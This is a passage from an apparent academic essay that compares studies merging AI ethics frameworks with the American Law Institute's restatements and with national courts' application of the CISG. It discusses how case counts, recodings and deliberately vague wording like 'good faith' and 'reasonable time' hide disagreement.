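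Butt and colleagues partly expose this weakness themselves. They regrouped the 154 obligations into eight broader controls, and all eight again drew on all three frameworks. They admit that their structural measures give no reason to prefer 12 controls to eight, although the broader version merges different tasks, such as designing a system so that people can supervise it and giving them a way to stop it. A single control called "manage AI responsibly" would also draw on all three frameworks. They also tried 36 narrower controls, but they built each from only one framework, so none could draw on all three.

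Another test found that every obligation had a working link to a control. But the crosswalk links human oversight to section A.15 of the ISO standard's annex and supplier assessment to A.18. *ISO 42001 requirements*, a guide from Vanta, which sells compliance software, lists the annex's nine areas as A.2 to A.10. By that numbering, neither A.15 nor A.18 exists. The software did not detect this because it checked the links against the crosswalk's own catalogue, not the standard. Butt and colleagues warn that a clean result does not show whether experts would accept the matches.

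They did not measure whether independent coders would match the obligations in the same way. They plan to give two practitioners a sample of 30 obligations, and say the crosswalk will need revision if the coding proves unstable. This test could at least show that the matching is unreliable. In a more demanding test, a company would prepare its evidence from the 12 controls alone, and separate auditors for the ISO standard and the AI Act would then judge whether the company had met the requirements of each.

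## How American restatements of law handled disagreement

Nobody has yet checked whether a second team would sort Butt and colleagues' 154 obligations the same way. Critics of a draft American restatement on consumer contracts did a similar check, recoding the court decisions behind the draft, and got different numbers. By then the American Law Institute had been turning conflicting decisions into single rules for almost a century, and lawyers had argued about its method for most of that time.

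### Why lawyers founded the institute

American lawyers in the early twentieth century complained that the law had become too uncertain and too complicated. Every state had its own courts, reported decisions kept multiplying, and judges in different states sometimes used the same legal term in different senses. If the courts in a lawyer's own state had never decided a question, she could look for a helpful case elsewhere, but her opponent might well find one from another state that decided the opposite.

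In February 1923, a committee led by Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, proposed a permanent institute to a meeting of judges, professors and practising lawyers in Washington. The institute would restate the law, field by field, in clear and uniform terms (Gold and Gordon, 2023, *The American Law Institute*). The committee also wanted to adapt the law to social needs. These aims could conflict, because a drafter who finds that most courts follow a bad rule can either report the rule or improve it.

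Some lawyers also worried that if nobody acted, the flood of decisions might force the country to replace judge-made law with "rigid legislative codes". Keyes (1985) quotes this warning from one of the early volumes in *The Restatement (Second)*.

### How a restatement is made and used

A reporter, usually a law professor, writes the first draft. Advisers who know the field and a group of interested members comment on it. The reporter revises the draft and takes it to the institute's council, which works rather like a board of directors, and then to an annual meeting of the members. The institute can publish a text as its own position only if both the council and the members approve it.

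Each section of a restatement normally has three parts. The black letter is the rule itself, in bold type. Comments explain the rule, often with short imaginary cases. The reporter's notes discuss real cases and other sources, but they are the reporter's own work and do not represent the institute's position.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* (2019), a draft for the members to vote on, opens with an extract from the style manual for reporters, who draft the restatements. Reporters have to find out which rule most courts apply, whether recent decisions are moving away from it, which rule fits best with the rest of the law, and which has the best effects. If 30 states have adopted one rule but the 20 that considered the question most recently adopted the other, the reporter may reasonably prefer the newer rule. The manual describes this weighing as "art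 and not science". So a restatement is not supposed to follow from a count, unlike Jobin and colleagues' list of the principles that most documents mention.

Judges do not have to follow a restatement. The institute's first director, William Draper Lewis, hoped that lawyers would accept the text as "prima facie" correct, meaning correct unless shown otherwise. In practice, restatements have a lot of influence. Balganesh found nearly 10,000 court opinions that mention them, and gives *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* as an example of a court treating one like a statute. The Supreme Court of California had to decide whether a man had wrongfully interfered with a company's computer system by sending it unwanted emails. The court explained what the law forbids "under section 218" of the restatement on torts, although section 218 only summarises what earlier judges had decided.

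### What a single rule leaves out

A restatement gives one version of each rule, even where courts disagree. The founders planned to make up for this with a treatise for each field, in which the reporter would cover the cases from every state. According to Gold and Gordon, this worked only for contracts and conflict of laws (the rules about which state's law applies to a dispute), because the reporters in those fields had already written their treatises.

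In the other fields, the first series of restatements, which the institute completed between 1923 and 1944, gave readers rules with comments and illustrations but little about the reasons for them or the decisions on the other side. Warren Seavey, the reporter for the law of agency, described the original restatement as "a set of rules stated with little explanation" (quoted in Crystal, *Codification and the Rise of the Restatement Movement*, 1979). Where the law was unclear, the drafters sometimes added a caveat and took no position, but they often picked a side. The institute's director, Herbert Goodrich, reported in 1948 that when opinion was divided, "naturally we chose the view we thought was right" (quoted in Richard Revesz's letter on The ALI Adviser).

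W. Barton Leach, who worked on the property restatement, described in 1937 how this could mislead a reader. Suppose a man's will leaves a farm to his widow for her lifetime, and then to a nephew if he reaches 21. The widow dies when the nephew is 19. Under an old rule, the nephew lost the farm because he was not yet 21 when she died. Under the restatement's rule, he could still inherit it at 21. Leach thought the new rule was sound, but everyone involved knew that the old one was still the law in many states. A lawyer in one of those states would find a statement that was "completely untrue in his jurisdiction", so Leach wanted explanatory notes. Keyes adds that the old rule was the majority rule at the time.

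Such cases were exceptions. Seavey cited a survey showing about 90 per cent agreement between the first restatements and decided cases on contested points. That is reassuring about the rules as a whole, but a reader could not tell from the black letter which rules were exceptions.

A shared definition could hide disagreement too. Joseph Beale, the reporter for conflict of laws, wanted one definition of "domicile", a person's legal home, to apply throughout his restatement. In 1925 the law professor Walter Wheeler Cook objected that the word's meaning depended on context. For instance, a court might require a person to have stronger ties to a state before the state could tax her estate than before she could get a divorce there. Beale's assistant replied that they had analysed the cases carefully and found a core meaning. Readers of AI principles could have the same argument about "transparency",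 but without the public record of decisions that Cook and Beale had.

### Promises with and without a bargain

The institute's first Restatement of Contracts, published in 1932, included one important disagreement in its black-letter rules. Courts normally enforce a promise only if there is consideration for it, which Section 75 defined as something the other person gives as part of a bargain. But Section 90 allowed courts to enforce some promises without a bargain.

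Suppose an aunt promises her nephew $5,000 towards a van so that he can start work as a plumber, and asks for nothing in return. He buys the van, and then she changes her mind. Under section 75 he has given no consideration, because she did not make the promise in exchange for his buying the van. He may still win under section 90 if he shows that she should have expected him to rely on the promise in a definite and substantial way, that he did, and that a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise.

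Grant Gilmore, a law professor, argued in *The Death of Contract* (1974) that the two sections came from opposed theories. In Crystal's account of the argument, Samuel Williston, the reporter for contracts, belonged to a school that wanted legal liability to be as limited and as certain as possible, and the narrow definition of consideration suited this aim. But Arthur Corbin, who also worked on the restatement, pointed to a significant number of cases in which courts had gone beyond this definition, many of them decided by the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo. The drafters therefore added section 90, which Gilmore thought could not be reconciled with the theory behind the rest of the restatement.

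Crystal disputes Gilmore's view that the whole restatement project was the legal establishment's defence against the legal realists, who denied that lawyers could reach the right answer by applying fixed concepts mechanically. The dates do not fit, since two leading realists, Herman Oliphant and Karl Llewellyn, cautiously welcomed the project in 1923. Corbin, whom Llewellyn also counted as a realist, helped with the drafting. This weakens Gilmore's account of why lawyers wanted restatements, but the contrast between the two sections remains.

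Keyes's account of section 90 is harder to reconcile with Gilmore's. According to Keyes, Williston himself found some support in the cases for enforcing such promises and persuaded the institute to include the rule. If so, section 90 was not simply a concession to his opponents. A general rule with an exception also doesn't have to involve two theories. Someone can believe that enforceable promises usually require a bargain and still think it unjust to leave the nephew with a van he can't afford.

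The two sections leave open how far the exception goes. A judge who thinks people should pay only for what they bargained for will rarely find that justice requires enforcement, while one who cares more about the nephew's loss will find it more often. If the van cost only $3,000, the two sections don't settle whether the aunt owes the $5,000 she promised or the $3,000 he spent.

Still, the drafters kept the disagreement in a form judges could use. A study that merges frameworks might have put both sections under a heading nobody opposes, such as "keeping promises".

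Section 90 also changed the law it was supposed to describe. According to Keyes, it came with no discussion of the cases, yet courts began to follow the doctrine because the institute had endorsed it. Merged lists of AI principles could have a similar effect. If an organisation adds fairness to its ethics code because a study that merged several frameworks reported a consensus on it, the next study will find more support for fairness than the first.

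### Blaming the mirror

*Blaming the Mirror* (Adams, 2007) collects decades of complaints about the institute. Alan Milner wrote in 1959 that the institute had taken care to keep sceptics out of its drafting meetings. It may have had an innocent reason, since people who doubt the value of legal rules can hardly help to write them without hypocrisy. But excluding sceptics meant that the drafters heard less from the people most likely to notice when a neat rule misrepresented the cases.

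Milner also thought the reporters had too much power. He cited Judge Charles Clark, who could not remember a reporter losing on any issue "if he persisted in his views long enough". Judge Richard Posner wanted more economists, psychologists and other non-lawyers involved, and Judge Paul Simmons complained that 26 states had no resident on the council. Shirley Abrahamson, a Wisconsin judge, pointed out in the institute's defence that not all of its advisers are lawyers.

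However, Adams warns that if the institute pursued diversity by trying to satisfy every school of legal thought, the result could be so "homogenized and uncontroversial that it would accomplish little". Merged AI principles have the same problem. For example, Floridi and Cowls folded the House of Lords committee's stricter ban into their rule about delegation.

The institute has sometimes dealt with this problem by leaving a dispute alone. At its 1959 meeting, after members discussed the roles of judge and jury in death penalty cases, someone asked whether the institute should take a position on abolishing the penalty. Goodrich advised against it because he expected the debate to go on forever and change nobody's opinion. The members could still do useful work on the narrower question of what judges and juries should each decide.

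Adams replies to the critics by comparing restatements to a mirror carried along a road, Stendhal's image for a novel, and says it is unfair to blame the mirror for the mud it reflects. Restatements may be cautious and slow to change, but so are the common-law courts whose decisions they reflect. Adams accepts that critics can fairly blame the institute for its own faults, especially any that interrupt how courts develop the law.

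This is a good reply to the charge of conservatism, but it is less convincing about lost disagreement. Courts in different states had left both rules about the nephew's farm in force, and the institute chose to print one of them.

The institute's leaders have disagreed about whether its job is only to state existing law. Revesz argues that restatements were never meant to be mere summaries. In a letter on The ALI Adviser, he quotes the founding report of 1923, which called for restatements that were "analytical, critical and constructive" and expected some of them to go against the weight of authority. The first series still mostly stated majority rules, which disappointed some participants. Clark complained in 1933 that the drafters were often "stating only the law that was". Keyes notes that Harrison Tweed, one of the institute's presidents, still said in 1957 that it "confines itself to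 stating the law as it is". Herbert Wechsler, the director from 1963 to 1984, openly wanted reporters to weigh whatever a good judge would weigh, and the council endorsed this in 1968.

Revesz also argues that "majority" law is not the same as "existing" law. In a state whose courts have adopted the minority rule, that rule is the law, and adopting the majority rule would change it. This is a strong argument against just counting states, since the institute has to give the minority states a reason if it wants them to change.

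Keyes objected mainly to the label "restatement". Keyes thought that many sections in the second series were simply the drafter's views, and that readers still took anything called a restatement for existing law. One European scholar had written in 1983 that the institute's drafters could claim to "state the existing American Law". The institute later required reporters to identify minority rules, which meets much of this objection, but only if the reporters know which rule is the majority one.

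### Counting the cases on consumer contracts

In 2012 the institute began a restatement on consumer contracts, which include the standard terms people accept when they shop online or install an app. The reporters were the law professors Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and, from 2014, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler. They did not believe that customers read such terms, and Marotta-Wurgler's research had shown that almost nobody does. McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, says this put them in a difficult position. Courts generally hold customers to terms they had a fair chance to read, and a restatement could not ignore that.

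The draft therefore made it easy for a company to add terms and relied on judges to strike out the worst of them. Under section 2, a term becomes part of the contract if the customer agrees to the transaction after receiving reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable opportunity to review it.

The reporters then tried to confirm that courts followed the rules in the draft. For each of several questions, they collected and coded all the decisions they could find, published or not. One question was whether a company's privacy policy can be part of its contract with a customer. If an airline's online promise not to share passengers' details is part of the contract, passengers can sue for breach when the airline shares them. But the same rule can hurt customers, because a company can also argue that customers agreed to whatever its policy allows.

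The study covered 51 decisions from 2004 to 2015. By the reporters' count, 40 of these addressed whether a privacy policy could be a contract. In 35 of the 40, the court either enforced the policy as a contract or indicated that it would if the usual requirements for a contract were met. The reporters concluded that courts were seven times more likely to recognise privacy policies as contracts than to refuse. They also reported a growing trend towards recognition, and found that later courts cited the decisions favouring it more often.

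### Two recounts

Klass (2019), in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law*, tried to reproduce these results using a partly coded list of decisions from the reporters. He found that only 15 of the 51 decisions addressed the question, even by criteria he considered generous. Courts had recognised the policy in 11 of those 15, a ratio of less than three to one.

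| Count | Decisions on the question | Recognise privacy policies as contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters' original study | 40 | 35 | 88% |
| Draft of April 2019 | 34 | 30 | 88% |
| Klass | 15 | 11 | 73% |

The most important disagreement was about cases where a customer complained of an invasion of privacy and the company cited its policy as a defence. For example, an email provider that scans users' messages to choose advertisements might argue, when a user sues, that she consented because its policy mentioned the scanning. When a court accepted this kind of defence, the reporters counted the decision as recognising a contract. Klass objected that the courts had applied rules about consent from other areas of law. A person can consent without a contract, as a guest does when she lets a friend take her photograph.

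Klass also found that most of the supposed trend had occurred by 2010, and that the share of supportive decisions fell somewhat afterwards. Most of the later decisions that cited a supposed leading case did not cite it on this point. The great majority of the 51 decisions came from federal trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other courts. Two thirds were on motions to dismiss, where a judge decides early in a case only whether a claim can go ahead.

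Levitin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, examined the two largest sets of decisions, one on companies that change their terms after the customer has signed up and one on "clickwrap", where a customer accepts terms by clicking a button such as "I agree". They coded 186 cases without looking at the reporters' codes, to avoid being influenced by them.

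Levitin and colleagues judged nearly two thirds of the cases on changed terms irrelevant, and nearly half of those on clickwrap. Some were disputes between businesses, some were decisions that a court had later overturned, and some depended on special statutes about credit cards. Some of the clickwrap cases involved no clickwrap. Most of the relevant clickwrap cases were about clauses governing where or how a customer may sue, such as those requiring private arbitration, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of small print. Levitin and colleagues also found that courts refused to enforce clickwrap materially more often than the reporters had thought.

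### The reporters' answer

In *Reporters’ Statement Concerning Research Methods*, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler replied that their critics had confirmed the rules. Even in Klass's small sample, courts had recognised privacy policies in 11 of 15 cases. In the critics' preferred sample of clickwrap cases, courts had enforced the terms 89 per cent of the time. The reporters said they had derived the rules from leading decisions in the traditional way and used the counts only as a "safety check".

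The reporters also defended including dicta, which are remarks a judge makes that are not needed to decide the case. For example, a judge may say that a privacy policy could be a contract and then dismiss the claim because the customer suffered no loss. The remark does not bind anyone, but it is some evidence of what that judge would do. The reporters are right to include such remarks, but readers cannot tell from a combined total how much of the support consists of them.

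Their point about the direction of the results is a good one, since neither recount found a majority for the opposite rule. But the critics had reduced the number of decisions supporting the privacy rule from 35 to 11, and in a sample of 15, reclassifying only four cases would turn 11 to 4 into 7 to 8. The reporters had also claimed a ratio, a trend and a pattern of influence, and showing that a majority remained did not support those claims.

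The clickwrap argument is also weak because the count does not show disagreement about what notice is reasonable. The reporters said that in the other 11 per cent of cases, courts had refused to enforce the terms because companies had not met the requirements of section 2. Since that section requires "reasonable" notice, a court supports the rule whether it enforces the terms or finds the notice inadequate. The rule could still have failed the test if courts had often rejected terms despite clear notice. But if two judges disagreed about whether a small grey link was reasonable notice, both decisions would count as support for section 2.

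The two sides also agreed on more than their tone suggests. Klass thought it "uncontroversial" that a contract can include terms about a customer's data. The difficult question was whether a policy that a company merely posts on its website becomes part of the contract without the customer's express consent. He feared that it could under the draft. A comment on section 1 of the 2019 draft says that the restatement is not intended to determine which privacy policies are contracts, only to supply rules for those that are. Worded that way, the comment depended much less on the count.

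Other scholars were divided. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, found the two recounts persuasive enough to recommend that the institute pause the project. McGowan (2019), in *Consumer Contracts and the Restatement Project*, thought the draft described the law accurately and that the critics mainly wanted contract law to do more for consumers. He noted that they could name few cases that would be decided differently under the draft.

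### What happened to the restatement

McCoy attributes most of the opposition to the content of the draft, not to the counts. She advised the project and worked with Levitin to recode the cases, so she was not a neutral observer, but her account of the drafting is detailed. The reporters had built their early drafts around "salience". A term is salient if it affects the decisions of a substantial number of customers, as the price usually does. They thought competition would keep salient terms fair, so judges should concentrate on the small print that customers ignore.

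Critics objected that courts had never used this concept, and that customers would need expensive expert evidence about the market to rely on it. Consumer groups and state attorneys general also thought section 2 made it too easy to bind people to terms they had not read. Business groups, by contrast, disliked the draft because they expected its stronger defences against unfair terms to cause more lawsuits.

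The members met to vote on 21 May 2019. They had a long and noisy argument and ran out of time after approving only section 1, on definitions. The reporters and members then negotiated over a series of new drafts. The members approved the restatement in May 2022, with further changes to follow, and the institute published it in 2024.

Section 2 kept its basic rule throughout, but the critics won several additions. Judges should read unclear standard terms against the company that supplied them, and interpret terms as consumers would reasonably expect. To decide whether notice was reasonable, they should consider all the circumstances, including the company's dealings with the particular customer. Customers can now challenge any term as unconscionable (grossly unfair), even if it is salient.

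McCoy says the compromise satisfied nobody and left the text full of tensions. Section 2 binds customers to terms after proper notice, while the new section on interpretation lets them argue that they never reasonably expected a particular term. Salience remains in the comments and the reporters' notes, where the reporters still advise judges not to strike down even "egregiously high" prices in ordinary cases. As with sections 75 and 90, the drafters kept two different ideas about fairness in one text and left judges to decide how much weight to give each.

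The history only partly supports the older complaints that Adams collected. The American Law Institute did not exclude its critics, since all eight people who recoded the cases with Levitin's team appear in its own lists of advisers and consulting members for the project. The reporters prevailed on section 2, as Clark would have predicted, but had to concede other points after the members refused to approve the draft.

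Outsiders had less chance to object. Balganesh notes that the institute opposed one member's attempt to make a draft public. Its records also do not show which compromises led to the final wording. Klass recommended that the institute revise its procedures if it wants to use case counts again, so that other scholars can check the counts.

### Recounting AI principles

The coders in the privacy dispute were law professors with a fairly narrow question and the same list of decisions, yet they disagreed about whether at least 25 of the 51 were relevant. Researchers who count AI principles make similar judgments when they decide whether a request for source code, or for an audit, belongs under transparency. So the count of 73 documents out of 84 in Jobin and colleagues' study depends partly on their coding, and another team could reasonably get a different number.

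The recount reduced the majority for the privacy rule from 88 to 73 per cent but did not reverse it, and a careful recount of AI documents would probably still find that most of them call for some kind of transparency. Recounts do more to undermine precise claims about size, rank or trends. Gornet and colleagues' keyword search moved trust from eighth place to first, which suggests that rankings of AI principles are at least as sensitive to the method as the privacy figures were.

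Counts are also most reliable when the claim being counted is weak. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepted that a privacy policy can be part of a contract, but this did not settle when a particular policy is. Counts of how many AI ethics frameworks support transparency have the same limitation.

Studies that merge AI ethics frameworks could adopt the institute's practice of identifying minority rules. Under "responsibility", for example, a merged list could record that some organisations want AI itself to be accountable and others insist that only humans can be. The list would be longer, but readers would know where the frameworks disagree.

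The comparison is limited because coders of AI principles may agree with one another more often than the lawyers did. It is easier to notice that a document mentions privacy than to work out what a court decided and whether a remark was necessary to the decision. The people who re-counted the cases also had views about what the law should be, as the reporters did, and no neutral party has settled which of them chose the right cases.

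The lawyers, however, were counting rulings in real disputes, while the 84 documents are declarations. Even if the coders all agreed on what the documents mention, they would know less about how the organisations would act in a particular case than the lawyers knew about how courts would rule.

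## What happened when national courts applied uniform law

A treaty that gives many countries the same rules is a harder test of common wording than an American restatement, because the judges who apply it, unlike American lawyers, trained in different legal traditions. The best-studied example is the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, adopted in Vienna in 1980.

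The convention mainly governs sales between businesses in different member countries, unless the businesses agree to exclude it. If an Italian factory sells shoes to a German shop, the convention covers how they form the contract, what each owes the other, and what the shop can claim if the soles come off. They can trade without first settling whether Italian or German sales law applies.

No international court hears appeals about the convention. National judges apply it, as do arbitrators chosen by the parties. Article 7(1) therefore requires them to have regard to the convention's international character, the need for uniform application, and "the observance of good faith in international trade". Lawyers were already arguing about good faith while drafting the text.

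### Good faith

Bridge explains in *Good Faith, the Common Law and the CISG* that "good faith" can mean anything from plain honesty to respecting the other party's interests at the expense of one's own. German law imposes a broad duty of good faith on people who make contracts. English law traditionally has no such general duty, although its more detailed rules often lead to the same results. An English buyer who has ordered rice for shipment in March can refuse a cargo that left in February, even if the buyer's only real reason is that rice has become cheaper. English judges tolerate this because they want traders to be able to rely on the exact terms of a contract.

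A 1978 draft of the convention required the parties to deal fairly and act in good faith while forming a contract. Opponents said that good faith had no settled international meaning, so judges would fall back on their own national ideas of it. The draft also set no penalty for breaking the rule. Supporters replied that every legal system recognised the idea and that courts would gradually work out what it required. Some developing countries wanted good faith but feared that "fair dealing" would mean the existing practices of richer trading nations.

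The drafters compromised by moving good faith out of the parties' duties and into the instructions for interpreting the convention. In Vienna, Italy proposed making it a duty again in forming, interpreting and performing contracts. The delegates overwhelmingly rejected this, mostly because they did not want to reopen the hard-won compromise.

The wording has since had two main readings. Under the literal reading, a judge who finds the convention unclear should prefer the interpretation that encourages good faith, but buyers and sellers have no separate duty to act in good faith. The broader reading relies on article 7(2), under which judges fill gaps in the convention from the general principles behind it. If good faith is one of these principles, buyers and sellers may owe it to each other.

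UNCITRAL's (2016) digest of court decisions on the convention reports rulings of both kinds. The convention requires a buyer who wants to end a contract to declare this to the seller. Some courts have excused buyers from the declaration when the seller had already refused to perform, a result they reached by either reading. The choice of reading matters more in another case, in which a court awarded damages for conduct contrary to good faith, because it is hard to see how anyone could owe damages for breaking a rule of interpretation.

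Walt (2015), in *Modest Role of Good Faith*, reports that courts and scholars increasingly count good faith among the convention's underlying principles. Mazzacano objects that the drafters never intended this. The 1980 vote in Vienna supports him, since the delegates rejected a duty of good faith. Supporters of that duty have therefore gained through the courts some of what they failed to get in the vote. The compromise in article 7 has also spread, because UNCITRAL used the article as the template for later conventions.

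### How long is a reasonable time?

Under Article 39(1), a buyer who receives defective goods must tell the seller what is wrong "within a reasonable time" after the buyer discovered the defect or ought to have discovered it. A buyer who waits too long normally loses every remedy and must pay the full price even for useless goods.

National laws had dealt with this very differently, according to Schwenzer's *National Preconceptions That Endanger Uniformity*. German courts usually allowed business buyers three to five working days to give notice. American courts often accepted notice after more than a month, because they saw the rule mainly as a protection against fraud. French law required no notice, only that the buyer sue within a short time, and courts often allowed two or three years.

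A uniform law from 1964 required buyers to give notice "promptly", which suited the German approach. The 1980 convention's drafters deliberately replaced this with "a reasonable time". Delegates from developing countries still worried that their traders would lose their rights under a rule they had never heard of. The conference therefore added article 44, which lets a buyer with a reasonable excuse for late notice reduce the price or claim damages, except for lost profit.

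Courts then had to decide how long a reasonable time was. The sources for these rulings are Schwenzer, Andersen's *Article 39 of the CISG and Its "Noble Month" for Notice-Giving* (2012), and CISG-online's database page *"Reasonable time" by period*.

| Court | Goods | When the buyer gave notice | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart, Germany, 1989 | Shoes | 16 days after delivery | Too late |
| Besançon, France, 1998 | Sportswear | After six months | In time |
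| German Supreme Court, 1999 | Grinding device for a paper machine | More than nine weeks after delivery | In time |
| Michigan, United States, 2001 | Production line for plastic pots | Up to almost six months after delivery began | In time |
| Arnhem, Netherlands, 2009 | Lemons and tangerines | 12 days after delivery | Too late |
| Bolzano, Italy, 2009 | Industrial machine | Four months after delivery | In time |

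The drafters wanted some of this variation. Fruit rots, so the seller needs to hear about a problem quickly. The Michigan buyer had a complicated machine that arrived in instalments, and its staff could not use it without the seller's engineers. But the goods alone do not easily explain why 16 days was too long for shoes in Stuttgart and six months was acceptable for sportswear in Besançon.

The rulings in the larger collection that UNCITRAL summarised also vary. Courts have held that notice given nine months after delivery was too late in one case and in time in another. Some judges have suggested a standard period that can be adjusted to the facts of each case, but their suggestions range from eight days after delivery to six weeks.

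### The homeward trend

Lawyers call one cause of these differences the *homeward trend*. NYU Law's "Professor Franco Ferrari publishes a paper in Spanish" defines it as the tendency to read the convention's expressions in light of the domestic law the interpreter was trained in.

Schwenzer describes how this happened in Germany. The German scholars who wrote the first commentaries on article 39 knew their own commercial code and the 1964 law, but not how other countries dealt with notice. They applied the old notice periods to the new text, and judges relied on their commentaries. A German judge could do this without rejecting the convention, sincerely believing that a reasonable time was about a week because careful buyers had always had that long.

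American judges brought different assumptions. In a 2004 case about evergreen trees sold in Mexico, a bankruptcy court in Oregon saw no reason to penalise the buyer for not giving notice of the defects sooner, because the selling season was over by the time they came to light and the seller could not have sent replacements. Andersen thinks this practical attitude makes some courts reluctant to treat notice as a formal requirement. Judges who disagree about a rule's purpose can therefore reach different verdicts under the same wording.

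The homeward trend can be reasonable. According to UNCITRAL, some courts think domestic decisions can help where the convention's wording closely follows domestic law. The American commercial code, like the convention, gives buyers a "reasonable time", so an American judge has some excuse for looking at how earlier judges applied the phrase. But if judges elsewhere also look to their own traditions, the convention's common text will have several national meanings.

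### How far the courts have moved closer

Schwenzer tried to bring German judges closer to the others. In a German commentary published in 1995, she suggested that courts should allow at least about a month for notice of defects in durable goods, unless special circumstances applied. Other lawyers came to call this the "noble month". She later wrote that she had wanted a period longer than the usual German one but short enough that the German courts could "stomach it".

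The suggestion clearly influenced the courts. Germany's Supreme Court mentioned the month that same year, and in 1999 it treated four weeks as the normal period for giving notice. In the 1999 case, a grinding device failed nine days after the buyer attached it to a paper-making machine. The buyer blamed its own staff until an expert traced rust in the paper to the device. The court allowed one week to decide whether to hire an expert, two for the expert's report and four to give notice. The buyer had complained after seven weeks, so it was just in time. The Swiss Supreme Court accepted a similar approach in 2003.

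Austria's Supreme Court seemed to accept a month in 1997, but a year later it chose fourteen days in total for examining the goods and giving notice. So courts in neighbouring countries with the same language and similar legal traditions still disagreed about how to apply the phrase.

Andersen looked at 23 German decisions on article 39 from 2005 onwards to see whether German courts still accepted the one-month period. Most were no help, because they were decided on other issues or would have had the same outcome under any standard. Four clearly endorsed the month, and Andersen concluded that German courts had given up the very short periods of their domestic law.

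But the choice between two weeks and a month didn't affect the result in any of those four cases. One buyer had complained within six days, and the others had waited six weeks, more than three months and several years. The decisions show that judges had adopted the word "month", but not that they would have protected a buyer who complained after three weeks. In 2019, a court in Naumburg used two weeks as its rule of thumb for goods that do not perish or change much in price, according to CISG-online. German courts have moved a long way from the Stuttgart ruling but have not settled on one period.

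Even supporters of a one-month notice period can disagree about a case. In 2005 a Frankfurt court ruled against a Ugandan buyer of used shoes, who had complained three weeks after the shoes became available in Mombasa. The seller did not dispute that the shoes were unusable. Schwenzer calls the decision highly problematic and biased towards the seller. Andersen defends it because the defect was obvious and the buyer should have inspected the shoes sooner.

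Lawyers have created several aids to help courts apply the convention uniformly. UNCITRAL runs a database of decisions. According to *The Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, the database held close to 1,000 rulings from 25 countries by mid-2001, nearly a third of them German. The CISG Advisory Council, a private body of experts named after the convention's abbreviation, publishes opinions on disputed points. In 2004 it said that courts must keep the time for examining goods separate from the time for giving notice. This contradicts the Austrian approach, but the council has no power over Austrian judges.

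UNCITRAL reports that more and more courts also cite foreign decisions, treating them as persuasive but not binding. This doesn't always help. In a 2004 case about frozen pork ribs, an American court looked abroad, as the convention encourages, and relied mostly on early German trial rulings about how quickly buyers must examine goods. These were the strict decisions that Schwenzer was trying to get German judges to abandon. Two years later, a New York court noted that foreign courts had rejected notice after only 22 days, but said that "those foreign decisions do not bind this Court" and accepted a longer period.

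Courts have done better on some narrower questions. They seem to agree that the buyer has to prove it gave notice. Several courts based this on their national law, and more based it on the convention itself. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein described, on a result but not on the reasons for it.

### Choosing vague words on purpose

Negotiators often know their words are vague. In *Purposeful Ambiguity as International Legal Strategy*, D'Amato (2010) says that international law is full of deliberate ambiguities, and his main example is the status of Taiwan. In 1972 the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese view that there is only one China, without saying it agreed. Each government could then describe the statement in its own way.

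The peace treaty between Israel and Jordan used a similar technique for water. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* found that the negotiators deliberately included several kinds of ambiguity, some of which helped each government reduce opposition by presenting the treaty differently at home. They did this when one side was more powerful, the future was uncertain, and giving up control would have been politically damaging. Countries may also need vague terms because their institutions differ in what they can deliver, which is how *Agree to Disagree?* (2020) explains vague environmental treaties.

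Deliberate ambiguity makes sense when a precise rule would fit badly and somebody can work out the details later. No single deadline suits both tangerines and a production line. Businesses that want certainty can write their own deadline into the contract, and courts have generally enforced such terms. Some businesses avoid the convention altogether. The standard contracts of the Grain and Feed Trade Association, whose members handle most of the world's trade in agricultural commodities, exclude it and choose English law.

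These escape routes mainly help traders who know about the problem. The Ugandan shoe buyer was the sort of person delegates from developing countries had worried about in Vienna. Ambiguity is also a poor choice when people must act on the text before anyone can interpret it. If a water treaty does not specify who gets less in a drought, the two countries will have to argue about it when both are short of water.

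### An imported phrase in British law

In 1993 the European Community adopted a directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. A standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it puts the consumer at a significant disadvantage. British courts therefore had to apply the phrase "good faith", which was familiar to continental lawyers but had no general role in English contract law.

Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, used this example to criticise the usual comparison of borrowed laws to transplanted organs, which are supposed to do the same job in a new body. According to Teubner, an imported rule is more like an irritant, which sets off unexpected changes in the law around it and in that law's ties to the rest of society. The phrase "good faith" also takes on a new meaning. Countries that adopt common wording to make their laws more alike may therefore create new differences.

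Teubner wrote before British courts had much experience with the directive. In 2001 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, interpreted good faith as requiring "fair and open dealing", and upheld a contract term that let a bank keep charging interest after a court had ordered a borrower to repay. The ruling gave "good faith" an English meaning, as Teubner would have expected, but one ruling can't show whether German judges would have decided differently.

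National courts can also ask the EU's Court of Justice what the directive means, and must follow its answer. The sales convention has no equivalent court. In a 2013 case about a Spanish mortgage, the Court of Justice told national judges to ask whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. Judges in different countries therefore start from the same question, though they still have to apply the test themselves.

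Pierre Legrand, a scholar of comparative law, doubts that common rules can bring legal systems together. In *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging*, Legrand (1996) argued that a rule is bound up with a whole culture, so similar rules reveal much less about two systems than people assume. English and continental lawyers differ in how they reason, how much they value systematic order, how they treat facts, and what they mean by a right. On this view, a German lawyer and an English lawyer can understand the same sentence differently.

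The history of the noble month partly supports Legrand. Andersen complains that German judges, who prefer clear doctrine, turned a flexible guideline into something close to a fixed deadline, while American judges ignored it. But German judges also began to accept notice that they would once have rejected, while still reasoning in a German way. A later chapter on Legrand's thesis, *Resisting Legal Convergence*, similarly notes that different systems often reach similar results by different routes. If the question is whether two courts would decide the same cases alike, the differences in legal culture that Legrand describes matter only when they change the result.

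### What a court can do that a list cannot

Everyone who voted for "a reasonable time" in 1980 could believe that the others meant roughly the same thing by it. But judges had to decide whether buyers like the one with the shoes in Stuttgart had a claim, so they had to apply the phrase to particular goods and a particular number of days, and explain the result. Anyone could then compare the German and French rulings and see that the countries had agreed on less than they thought.

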